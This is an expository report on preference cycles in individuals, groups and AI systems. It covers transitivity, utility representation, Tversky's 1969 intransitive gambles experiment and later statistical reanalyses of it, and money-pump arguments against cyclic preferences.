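# Preference cycles in people, groups and AI agents, and how to choose despite them

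## What a preference cycle is and why it is a problem

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She cannot rank the three options from best to worst, and whichever one she takes, she would rather have another. Most of economics and decision theory assumes that preferences contain no such cycles.

Individuals, groups and AI systems can all have preference cycles. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, reported cycles in students' choices between gambles. A group that decides by majority can have a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. An AI system can learn one from the human comparisons in its training data, or produce one in its own judgments when it compares options two at a time.

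### Preference, indifference and the grains of sugar

A preference relation lists, for each pair of options, which one the chooser prefers. Strict preference means she likes x better than y. Indifference means she finds them equally good. Weak preference covers both cases and means she finds x at least as good as y.

The relation is complete if, for every pair of options, she finds at least one at least as good as the other. This is a substantial assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The missing comparison makes her preferences incomplete, but it does not create a cycle.

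The relation "at least as good as" is transitive if anyone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Strict preference and indifference are then transitive too. A relation can fail this condition without containing a cycle, and the standard example uses 1,000 cups of coffee, numbered 0 to 999, each with as many grains of sugar as its number. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between cups 999 and 998, between cups 998 and 997, and so on down to cup 0. But she clearly prefers cup 0 to cup 999, so her indifference is not transitive.

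Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preferences of this kind. Each cup gets a number u for how good it tastes, and the drinker prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) is at least some threshold, the smallest difference she can notice. She can still choose easily: if she needs a difference of 100 grains to taste anything, she prefers no cup to any of cups 0 to 99, so she can take any of those.

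A relation is acyclic if it contains no chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Every transitive relation is acyclic, but some acyclic relations are not transitive. The coffee drinker's preferences are one example, and another is preferring A to B and B to C but being indifferent between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a broader definition, calling preferences cyclic if a loop contains even one strict step, which would include the coffee drinker's. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976, as *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) recounts, that a complete ranking can respect all of a person's strict preferences and all her ties only if she has no loop containing a strict step. No ranking of the 1,000 cups, for example, can keep every tie between neighbours and still put cup 0 above cup 999. But the drinker can still choose a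 cup, so in this report "cycle" will mean a loop in which every step is strict.

Mild failures can add up to a cycle. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The scores below are invented to illustrate the example. Suppose she notices a difference in attractiveness only if it is larger than one point.

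| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she notices only the red balls, box 2 to box 3 because she notices only the green ones, and box 3 to box 1 because she notices only the blue ones. Her preferences form a cycle even though each box totals three points. A shopper who perceived the differences more precisely and added up the scores would be indifferent between all three boxes. This cycle comes from imprecise perception, but some cycles have other causes.

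### What a cycle rules out

A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. No utility function can represent a preference cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

Conversely, a complete and transitive relation on a finite set always has a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as. If the chooser prefers x to y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. The count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y does not, so x gets the higher number. Tversky notes that the result extends to countable sets. Only the order of the numbers carries information. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with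 Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that any increasing transformation of them represents the same preferences.

The coffee drinker has no utility function in this strict sense, but her preferences can be represented by numbers with a threshold. Cycles differ from the milder failures because they cannot be represented even this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, numbers plus a positive threshold, which may differ from pair to pair, can represent a relation on a finite set if and only if the relation is acyclic. Each strict preference still requires a higher number for the preferred option, so each option in a cycle would need a number higher than its own.

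A preference cycle can also leave the chooser without a best option. An option is unbeaten if the chooser strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. If the menu contains only A, B and C, and the chooser strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then no option is unbeaten. Without cycles, a finite menu always has an unbeaten option. To see why, suppose the chooser starts with any option and keeps switching to one they strictly prefer to the current one. Returning to an earlier option would complete a cycle, so they never return to one. Because the menu is finite, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an unbeaten option.

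Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, state that every finite menu has an unbeaten option if and only if the relation is acyclic. They conclude that economists often assume more than they need, since transitivity is convenient but acyclicity is enough for choice. The result refers to every menu because a person with a cycle may still have an unbeaten option in some menus. If a fourth option D beats A, B and C, she can choose D, and she lacks an unbeaten option only when D is unavailable.

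One common argument that preference cycles are a problem is that preferences exist to guide choice, and a cycle gives no guidance among its members. Another is that a trader could exploit a cycle to lead its owner into a sure loss. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a third, comparing preference to length. If "longer than" went in circles, measuring length would make no sense, and he thought we should interpret "preferred to" in the same spirit. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reports a reply from the economist Paul Anand, who compares preference to winning in sports instead. A lower-ranked team may have the right line-up to beat the champions, and nobody thinks this makes nonsense of winning. Veit himself thinks the transitivity axiom is indispensable in models that must assign utilities and misleading in some others.

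The argument from guidance seems the most robust of these for our purposes, because it doesn't depend on any view of what rationality is. But it supports only acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity, and it assumes that the chooser must take one of the options on the menu outright.

### Numbers for pairs

If one number per option cannot represent a cycle, one number per pair can. Let v(x, y) be positive when the chooser prefers x to y, negative when she prefers y to x, and zero when she is indifferent. Consistency requires only that swapping the options flips the sign:

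v(x, y) = −v(y, x)

The economist Wayne Shafer introduced functions of this type for nontransitive preferences in 1974. An example in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) sets v(x, y) = v(y, z) = 1/2 and v(x, z) = −1/2. The sign rule then gives v(z, x) = 1/2, so x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Ordinary utility is the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case the three values around any triangle must sum to zero, since

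[u(x) − u(y)] + [u(y) − u(z)] + [u(z) − u(x)] = 0.

In the example, the values around the loop sum to 3/2. Differences in utility around a loop must sum to zero, so no choice of u can produce these values. The same is true of any cycle, because all the values around the loop are positive. The preferences depend only on the signs of the values. If the preferences are transitive on a finite set, differences in some utility function will have the same signs, though perhaps not the same sizes.

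In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) interpret the size of v as strength of preference, so decisions are hard when v is near zero. For a group, the majority margin (the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x) is a function of the same form.

### Choices that vary

Real choosers do not give the same answer every time. Write p(x, y) for the probability that the chooser picks x from the pair x and y, so that p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. Tversky proposed to treat x as the preferred option when the person picks it more than half the time. The matching version of transitivity is weak stochastic transitivity:

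whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, p(x, z) is at least 1/2 as well.

It would be natural to take a violation as proof of cyclic preferences. It is not proof, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the standard counterexample. Each time a person chooses, she follows one of three rankings, each with probability 1/3: x over y over z, y over z over x, or z over x over y. Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. So p(x, y) = p(y, z) = p(z, x) = 2/3, which violates the condition, although at every moment she has a perfectly transitive ranking. An account of this kind is a mixture model. (With three voters in place of the three moods, the same count gives a majority cycle.)

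Many methods for learning from comparisons start instead from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score s and sets

p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

If the scores of x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, then x beats y about 73% of the time, y beats z equally often, and x beats z about 88% of the time. With u(x) = e^s(x), the formula becomes u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)). *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) bases its representation of binary choice on this ratio and treats pairs in which one option never wins separately.

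Under the formula, an option wins at least half the time exactly when its score is at least as high, so the model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity whatever the scores. It rules out cycles for the same reason ordinary utility does. We can write the log-odds, log[p(x, y) / p(y, x)], as v(x, y), which changes sign when the options are swapped. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that v(x, y) equals s(x) − s(y). For the person with three rankings, each of the three log-odds is log 2, about 0.69, so they sum to about 2.08, but the model requires a sum of zero. If the model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it gives x, y and z the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every choice, so its predictions don't show the cycle.

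### Removing a cycle or leaving it in place

One way to handle a cycle is to eliminate it by changing the preferences, the data or the model until a single ranking remains. A person might reconsider and withdraw one of her three preferences. An analyst might discard the weakest comparison or fit Bradley–Terry scores. The other way is to tolerate the cycle and use a choice method that works despite it.

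Someone who tolerates a cycle can still have an unbeaten option if she may also draw lots. The proof that a cycle has no unbeaten member covered only a menu of A, B and C. Suppose she compares lotteries by the average value of v, each step of the cycle has strength 1/2, and a lottery gives each option a 1/3 chance. Against A, the lottery scores 0 when it yields A, −1/2 when it yields B and 1/2 when it yields C, for an average of zero. The same holds against B and C, so she prefers none of the three to the lottery. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) builds on a general theorem that when mixtures are available, continuous and convex preferences always leave something unbeaten, with or without cycles. People may still not want to settle a decision by lot.

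Asking the following four questions about each method makes it easier to compare such different methods in the cases ahead. The questions are a working set, not an established standard, although parts of them have precedents.

1. Does the method always return a choice?
2. Does it avoid a sure loss, meaning a series of trades, each acceptable on its own, that leaves the chooser worse off for certain?
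3. Does it pick the plain best option when there is no cycle?
4. Does a small change in the input leave the output nearly unchanged?

For voting, Condorcet's principle is a stricter version of the requirement in the third question. It says to choose the option that a majority prefers to each of the others whenever there is one, even if the others form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt adopt this principle and also require continuity, which means that a slight change to two options leaves a strict preference between them intact. The fourth question extends this requirement to slight changes in the data.

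A method that passes the third test cannot pass the fourth everywhere. Even with only two options, the choice must jump from A to B when the preference moves from barely favouring A to barely favouring B. But we can ask that a method add no other jumps. The rule that discards the weakest link of a cycle does add them. Suppose that A beats B with strength 0.30, B beats C with 0.20, and C beats A with 0.21. The rule drops the preference for B over C, which puts C on top. If 0.20 rises to 0.22, the rule drops the preference for C over A instead, which puts A on top and C at the bottom, even though all three pairwise preferences still point the same way.

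## Tversky's gambles: do individual people have cyclic preferences?

How much these methods matter for individuals depends on whether individuals have cyclic preferences, which psychologists have disputed for more than fifty years. Tversky lists seven earlier experiments that tested choices against weak stochastic transitivity, none of which found a significant violation. He instead started from a rule of choice that leads to cycles, then built options on which a person using that rule would show one. He wanted to know whether an experimenter can produce reliable cycles and under what conditions, and he left open whether human preferences are transitive in general.

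### The experiment

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, with the prize printed in dollars and the chance of winning shown as the black part of a disc. Participants could compare prizes exactly but had to judge the chances by eye, so they could not calculate expected values. With each step from a to e, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by 1/24, so the expected value increases.

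In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbours (a and b, b and c, and so on) and three times between the extremes, a and e. Tversky kept the eight who favoured the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but favoured e over a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between all ten pairs four times per session, for a total of 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and nobody could answer "indifferent". After each session, each participant played the gamble he had chosen on one randomly selected trial, and received no other pay.

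The next table gives the percentage of trials in which each participant chose the gamble with the higher prize. The pairs are ordered from neighbouring gambles on the left to the extremes on the right.

| Participant | a–b | b–c | c–d | d–e | a–c | b–d | c–e | a–d | b–e | a–e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 65 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
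| 3 | 75 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 35 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 55 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 20 |
| 7 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 65 | 40 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| 8 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 85 |

Participant 1 mostly chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but took e over a 85% of the time. If a person prefers whichever option they choose more than half the time, this is a cycle through all five gambles. Participants 3 and 6 have the same cycle, and participants 2, 4 and 5 have shorter ones. Tversky judged that participants 7 and 8 seemed to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, although participant 7's figures contain one cycle (b over a, a over d, d over b) in which each option was chosen over the next at most 60% of the time.

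### A rule that leads to cycles

The rule behind the design is the lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the chooser consults one attribute before the other, and "semiorder" refers to Luce's theory of preferences with a threshold, which covered the drinker who could not taste one grain of sugar. If two gambles' chances of winning differ by more than some threshold, the chooser takes the one with the better chance. Otherwise, the chooser takes the one with the larger prize.

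Suppose the threshold is 2/24. The chances of winning gambles a and b differ by only 1/24, so the chooser ignores the difference and takes a for its larger prize. She takes b over c and c over d for the same reason. But the chances for a and d differ by 3/24, which is too much to ignore, so she takes d for its better odds. She therefore prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a.

With this threshold, the rule gives participant 1's majority choice in all ten pairs. A threshold of 3/24 does the same for participant 6, and so does a threshold of 1/24 for participant 4, except that participant 4 split evenly between a and b. No single threshold works for participant 3, who chose a over d but e over b, although the chances of winning differ by 3/24 in both pairs.

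Participant 4 told Tversky in an interview that he chose this way, going by the payoff when two gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The other participants were almost certain that theirs were transitive.

The cycles depend a good deal on how the experimenter spaces the options. Tversky gave 36 other students the preliminary test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met his criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in prize to ten cents.

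In a second experiment, students compared college applicants instead of gambles, using scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is a fair reason to ignore small gaps. Of 36 students, 15 passed a preliminary test. He estimated how large a gap each of them would ignore and chose the test profiles to fit. In the main session 30.7% of triples of applicants were intransitive, compared with 19.9% expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under the lexicographic semiorder. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but he also found the semiorder rule a reasonable way to choose.

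A person can use the information that the rule ignores and still have a cycle. Suppose two gambles are k steps apart, and the chooser gives the better chance a weight of k² and the larger prize a weight of 2.5k (the numbers are invented). The chooser then takes the larger prize when the gambles are one step apart (2.5 against 1) or two (5 against 4), and the better chance when they are three steps apart (9 against 7.5) or four (16 against 10). Across the ten pairs of gambles, these are the same choices that the rule gives with a threshold of 2/24.

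Tversky called this the additive difference model. The chooser takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage by some increasing function, and adds up the results:

v(x, y) = φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of an option on the two attributes, and each φ changes sign when the options are swapped, so v is the kind of function on pairs that can represent cycles. Tversky proved that with two attributes the model is transitive only if φ₁ and φ₂ are the same function up to a change of units. With three or more attributes, every φ must be proportional to the difference in values on its attribute. So if people compare options attribute by attribute, their preferences are transitive only under rather special conditions.

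### Were the cycles statistically significant?

With 20 choices per pair, some majorities will favor the wrong gamble by chance. Tversky therefore compared how well a model fit the data when its choice probabilities could take any values and when they had to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. His test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for participants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It rejected the lexicographic semiorder only for participant 8.

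In 1985 the mathematical psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. He had used the chi-square distribution, which is suitable when a hypothesis fixes probabilities at definite values. Weak stochastic transitivity only restricts which side of 1/2 they fall on. If the data violate it, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the hypothesis allows, where the test statistic follows a different distribution. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) recount in *Transitivity of Preferences* that only one participant's violation remained significant under the right distribution. They also found that the correction had gone largely unnoticed, with fewer than 25 citations in 20 years, compared with more than 600 for Tversky's paper.

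One out of eight may still be too low. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used newer, more accurate statistical methods in *Violations of transitive preference* and counted three of the eight.

Forcing people to choose can also make indifference look like a cycle. Suppose someone is indifferent between three gambles and picks at random. Leaving ties aside, her majority choices in the three pairs can come out in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles, so she will appear to have a cycle about a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that experimenters let people say they are indifferent. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) instead let people avoid a choice at a cost. They showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each to find out whether varying choices reflect learning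 or indifference.

### The adviser and the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues also had a more basic objection, which would apply even if every violation were significant. They illustrate it with a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two places on campus. Each pair of places comes up 30 times. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times, so Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

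In fact she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, with the library next closest; on Wednesdays beside the library, with the coffee shop next; and on Fridays beside the coffee shop, with the alumni centre next. Jim has pooled choices from three transitive rankings, so his adviser's choices are an example of the mixture model.

Mixture models need a different test. If the chooser always has some transitive ranking in mind, then whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. So p(x, z) must be at least the probability that she ranks x above y and y above z at the same time.

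How small can that joint probability be? She fails to rank x above y with probability 1 − p(x, y), and fails to rank y above z with probability 1 − p(y, z). Even if these failures never coincide, they take up at most 2 − p(x, y) − p(y, z) of the total. What remains is at least p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1. Hence p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1, or

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. For Jim's adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the inequality allows. A second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. If there are at most five options and people must choose one from each pair, a mixture of strict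 rankings can produce any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Participant 1 violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but chance could easily produce violations of that size (p = 0.34). Participant 3 violated seven, significantly (p = 0.01), and participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). Testing 18 people at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues think 18 is the right number to use because Tversky had picked his eight participants from an original 18 as the most likely to show cycles.

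They then tested 107 datasets from other studies, each of which pooled the choices of many people. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is fewer than the five or so that a 5% error rate would allow. They do not give this result much weight themselves, and it seems to be weak evidence about individuals, because pooling could hide a minority with cyclic preferences.

Their own experiment is more informative. They repeated Tversky's design with 18 unscreened students, adjusting the prizes for inflation. They also added a set of gambles with equal expected values and a set with non-cash prizes, such as 40 film rentals. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, in both cash sets. Those two significant results out of 54 are fewer than expected by chance. In simulations, the test rejected the mixture model 77% of the time when the true choice probabilities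 were drawn at random from those the model rules out.

But someone can pass this test and still have a cycle. A person with a fixed cycle who makes a mistake in one choice out of three will choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each. Jim's adviser does the same, so the test cannot distinguish them. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might account for the same data, but they prefer the transitive account because it is simpler.

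Failing the test also doesn't prove a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example, based on work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, of a person who always prefers x to y to z. She errs 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, but 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. Then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which violates the inequality even though her preferences never change.

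### Estimating errors from repeated choices

Birnbaum and his colleagues argued in *Risky decision making* (2016) that the earlier evidence for systematic cycles was not decisive. Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error method, uses whole patterns of answers to separate changes of preference from mistakes. The experimenter presents each pair of gambles at least twice in a session and assumes that the person's true preferences stay fixed throughout it, so if the person gives different answers to the same question, at least one must be an error.

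Suppose a person answers the same question twice and errs with probability e each time, independently. Her two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of repeated questions get different answers, e is 0.10.

Once we know the error rate, we can calculate how often errors alone would produce a cycle. Suppose a person truly prefers x to y, y to z and x to z. Her answers form a cycle if she errs only on the last pair, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. She gives that same cycle twice in one session with a probability of only 0.7%, compared with 53% for a person who truly has the cycle. Cycles that recur within a session are therefore much better evidence of cyclic preferences than single ones, and by counting them the experimenter can estimate how common each preference pattern is, including the cyclic ones.

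The method can also distinguish two people whom the triangle inequality could not. If Jim's adviser makes no errors and answers all three questions on one day, her answers never form a cycle. The person with a fixed cycle and an error rate of one third gives that cycle on 8 days out of 27. This assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session. If the adviser moved between buildings while answering, the method would count some of her changes of ranking as errors.

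### Comparing transitive and intransitive models

A test can fail to reject the transitive model just because there is too little data. Ranyard and colleagues therefore compare its fit with that of models with cycles. They report that in their 2020 study, a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model, with parameters that imply a cycle, fitted six of his eight participants well. But weak stochastic transitivity had also fitted five of those six well in the 1985 analysis.

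Bayes factors are better suited to this situation. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the parameter values the model allows. A model that could fit almost any data therefore gains little support from fitting the data observed. Ranyard and colleagues report that Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used this method in 2014 to compare the transitive models with one that places no restrictions on the choice probabilities. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's participants and against the triangle inequalities for three. Across four later replications, there was strong evidence against each condition for between a fifth and a quarter of the participants.

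The 2024 paper reanalyses the original data and the four replications. It compares the additive difference model with a threshold model that includes a noisy version of the lexicographic semiorder. A model that implies violations of weak stochastic transitivity fit best for two thirds of the participants for whom these models make predictions. The additive difference model did significantly better than the threshold model for about 20% of all participants. Most people whose choices strongly supported the intransitive form of the additive difference model also gave strong evidence against the transitive models.

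Daniel Kahneman and Tversky later attributed the 1969 results to editing, in which people drop small differences before they evaluate the options. Their prospect theory could then keep a transitive evaluation of the edited options. If some people weigh all the differences and still have cycles, as Ranyard and colleagues suggest, editing cannot be the whole explanation.

The true-and-error analysis and the model comparisons both depend on how the analyst models noise, so someone could still propose a transitive model with a different kind of noise.

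### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to close this gap using data on how long people take to choose. People decide slowly and make many mistakes when two options are almost equally good to them, but decide quickly and rarely choose wrongly when one is clearly better. If mistakes caused most cycles, then cycles should usually contain at least one slow choice.

The paper uses two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between gambles much like Tversky's. In the first, which Davis-Stober and colleagues published in 2015, 60 people faced each of 20 pairs of gambles 48 times. In the second, which Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues published in 2010, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times in a brain scanner.

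| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Potential cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Average number violating weak stochastic transitivity | 19.53 | 47.19 |
| Of these, number with only fast choices | 10.62 | 42.59 |

A choice counts as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median. The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking, because the potential cycles overlap. Regenwetter and colleagues show that reversing a single preference in a ranking of 102 options can create one three-option cycle or a hundred, depending on which preference is reversed. The share of cycles with only fast choices is more informative. It was 54% in the first dataset and 90% in the second.

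The formal test is stricter. For a pair x and y, let N(x, t) be the number of trials in which the person chose x and took no longer than t. The test counts x as preferred to y only if x is ahead or level at every time limit:

N(x, t) ≥ N(y, t) whatever the value of t.

An option that wins a majority only through slow choices fails the test, since its majority may consist of mistakes.

In the Kalenscher data, participant 26 chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble in 60%. These majority choices form a cycle, but the last preference fails the test, so the case is inconclusive. Participant 27 chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. All three preferences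 pass, and the cycle counts as genuine in the paper.

Participant 27's cycle also runs in the opposite direction from the one Tversky predicted. This person chose by probability when the gambles were close together and by prize when they were further apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a cycle in this same direction to illustrate the kind they found most often. A lexicographic semiorder can produce such a cycle if the chooser compares the prizes first, but Tversky built his gambles around a different rule.

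In the May 2024 version, every preference passed the test for 21% of the potential cycles in the Davis-Stober data and 54% in the Kalenscher data. Of these, the average share per person that were genuine cycles was 19.24% in the Davis-Stober data, with a range of 2% to 40%, and 13.83% in the Kalenscher data, with a range of 0% to 50%. These are percentages of potential cycles, not of people with cyclic preferences. The Lancaster University repository still listed the study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues as an unrefereed working paper in December 2025.

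The paper presents the result as independent of any model of noise, but it rests on the assumptions that noise averages out to zero for each pair and that a stronger momentary preference always means a faster choice. Jim's adviser shows why the second assumption matters. Between the alumni centre and the library, she ranks the alumni centre one place higher on Mondays and Fridays, but the library two places higher on Wednesdays. If she decides faster when the gap is larger, her minority choices will be the quickest and the test will rightly not report a preference. If she takes equally long every day, each two-thirds majority passes at every time limit, and the test reports a cycle that she does not have. So the test rules out changing rankings as an explanation only to the extent that people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

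A second limitation is the small number of choices. The theorem assumes that we know the true probabilities and response times, but one preference in participant 27's cycle is based on 12 choices out of 20. Someone choosing by coin flip would reach 12 or more about a quarter of the time, although she would also have to meet the condition on speed. The Bayes factors also support cyclic preferences, and they don't use response times, so it seems likely that some people do have cyclic preferences among gambles like these. Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how many people do, and both were applied to options that researchers designed to elicit cycles.

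## Trading in a circle: the money pump

A person with a preference cycle may lose money, because a trader can charge her for each swap around the cycle. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes the standard example, from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The head of department lets him move from the assistant post to the associate post for $25, and then to the full professorship for another $25. The head then offers to move him back to the assistant post, again for a fee.

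Mr S. has paid $50 by now, and the story stops before the third trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells it with a dean who completes the circle. The candidate starts with the full professorship (contract A). She pays the dean $20 to switch to the assistant professorship (C), $20 more for the associate professorship (B), and another $20 to get A back. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

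### What the argument assumes

If the candidate prefers A to B, there must be a fee small enough that she still prefers A with the fee, written A−, to B. Her past trades must not change her preferences, so that she wants A over B just as much after two payments as before. She must also treat each trade as if it were the only choice she would ever make.

The fee can be something other than money, such as time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tells the story with pizza toppings and a penny, and adds that the penny can stand for the time someone wastes swapping slices. The dean also doesn't have to charge for every trade. If the swaps from A to C and from C to B are free and only the swap from B back to A costs $20, the candidate still pays $20 for A, which she could have kept for free.

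Gustafsson makes the argument harder to establish by requiring that the candidate know the dean's whole plan in advance. If she lost to someone who knew more than she did, the loss would not show that anything was wrong with her preferences.

### Looking ahead

If the candidate knows the plan, she can foresee the loss. The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that such a person may refuse to trade. Gustafsson works out what she would do by backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and then using that prediction to settle the earlier ones. Suppose only the last trade costs anything. She would make that trade, swapping B for A−. Accepting B at the second trade therefore means ending up with A−, and she would rather keep C. Accepting C at the first trade therefore means keeping it, and she prefers C to A. So she takes the first trade, refuses the second, and pays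 nothing.

Włodek Rabinowicz answered this in 2000 with a more persistent trader. The dean announces that he will make exactly three offers and repeat any she refuses. She will accept the third offer whatever she holds, because it is always a swap to something she prefers. If she accepted the first offer, accepting the second leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. If she refused the first offer, accepting the second leads to B and refusing it leads to C. She prefers A− to B and B to C, so she would accept the second offer in either case. The first offer is therefore a choice between A− and B, so she accepts it and ends up paying.

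This argument relies on a prediction about what she would do after refusing the first offer, but it also implies that refusing would be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake may not trust herself to avoid the next. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that Rabinowicz overlooked this when he defended his version.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a pump that avoids the difficulty, in which the dean asks for his fee at the start.

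| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A but pays $20 (A−), and the dean leaves | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B, and the dean leaves | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C | She keeps A for nothing |

At offer 3 she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So at offer 2 she would be choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B. At offer 1 she is therefore choosing between A− now and B later, and she takes A− because she prefers it. She ends up paying $20 for a contract she could have kept by refusing all three offers.

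Here every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings, so she only has to trust herself at points she can reach without a mistake. Suppose she could reach offer 3 without a mistake. At offer 2 she would have known that she would go on to take C, and she prefers B to C, so refusing B would have been a mistake. She therefore cannot reach offer 3 without a mistake. Now suppose she could reach offer 2 without a mistake. She would take B, since refusing it would be a mistake. But she would have known that at offer 1, and she prefers A− to B, so refusing A− would have been a mistake too. She therefore cannot rationally refuse the first offer. If her preferences stay the same when a penny is added to every option, she pays more than $1,000,000 in a longer version of the tree.

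The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule called self-regulation to block this. Under the rule, she avoids, where she can, any option that may lead to an outcome she would not have picked from the full list at the start. She would not have picked A− from a list that also contained A, so she refuses offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the argument in the last paragraph still applies to her, and he also gives a tree in which the rule does not protect her.

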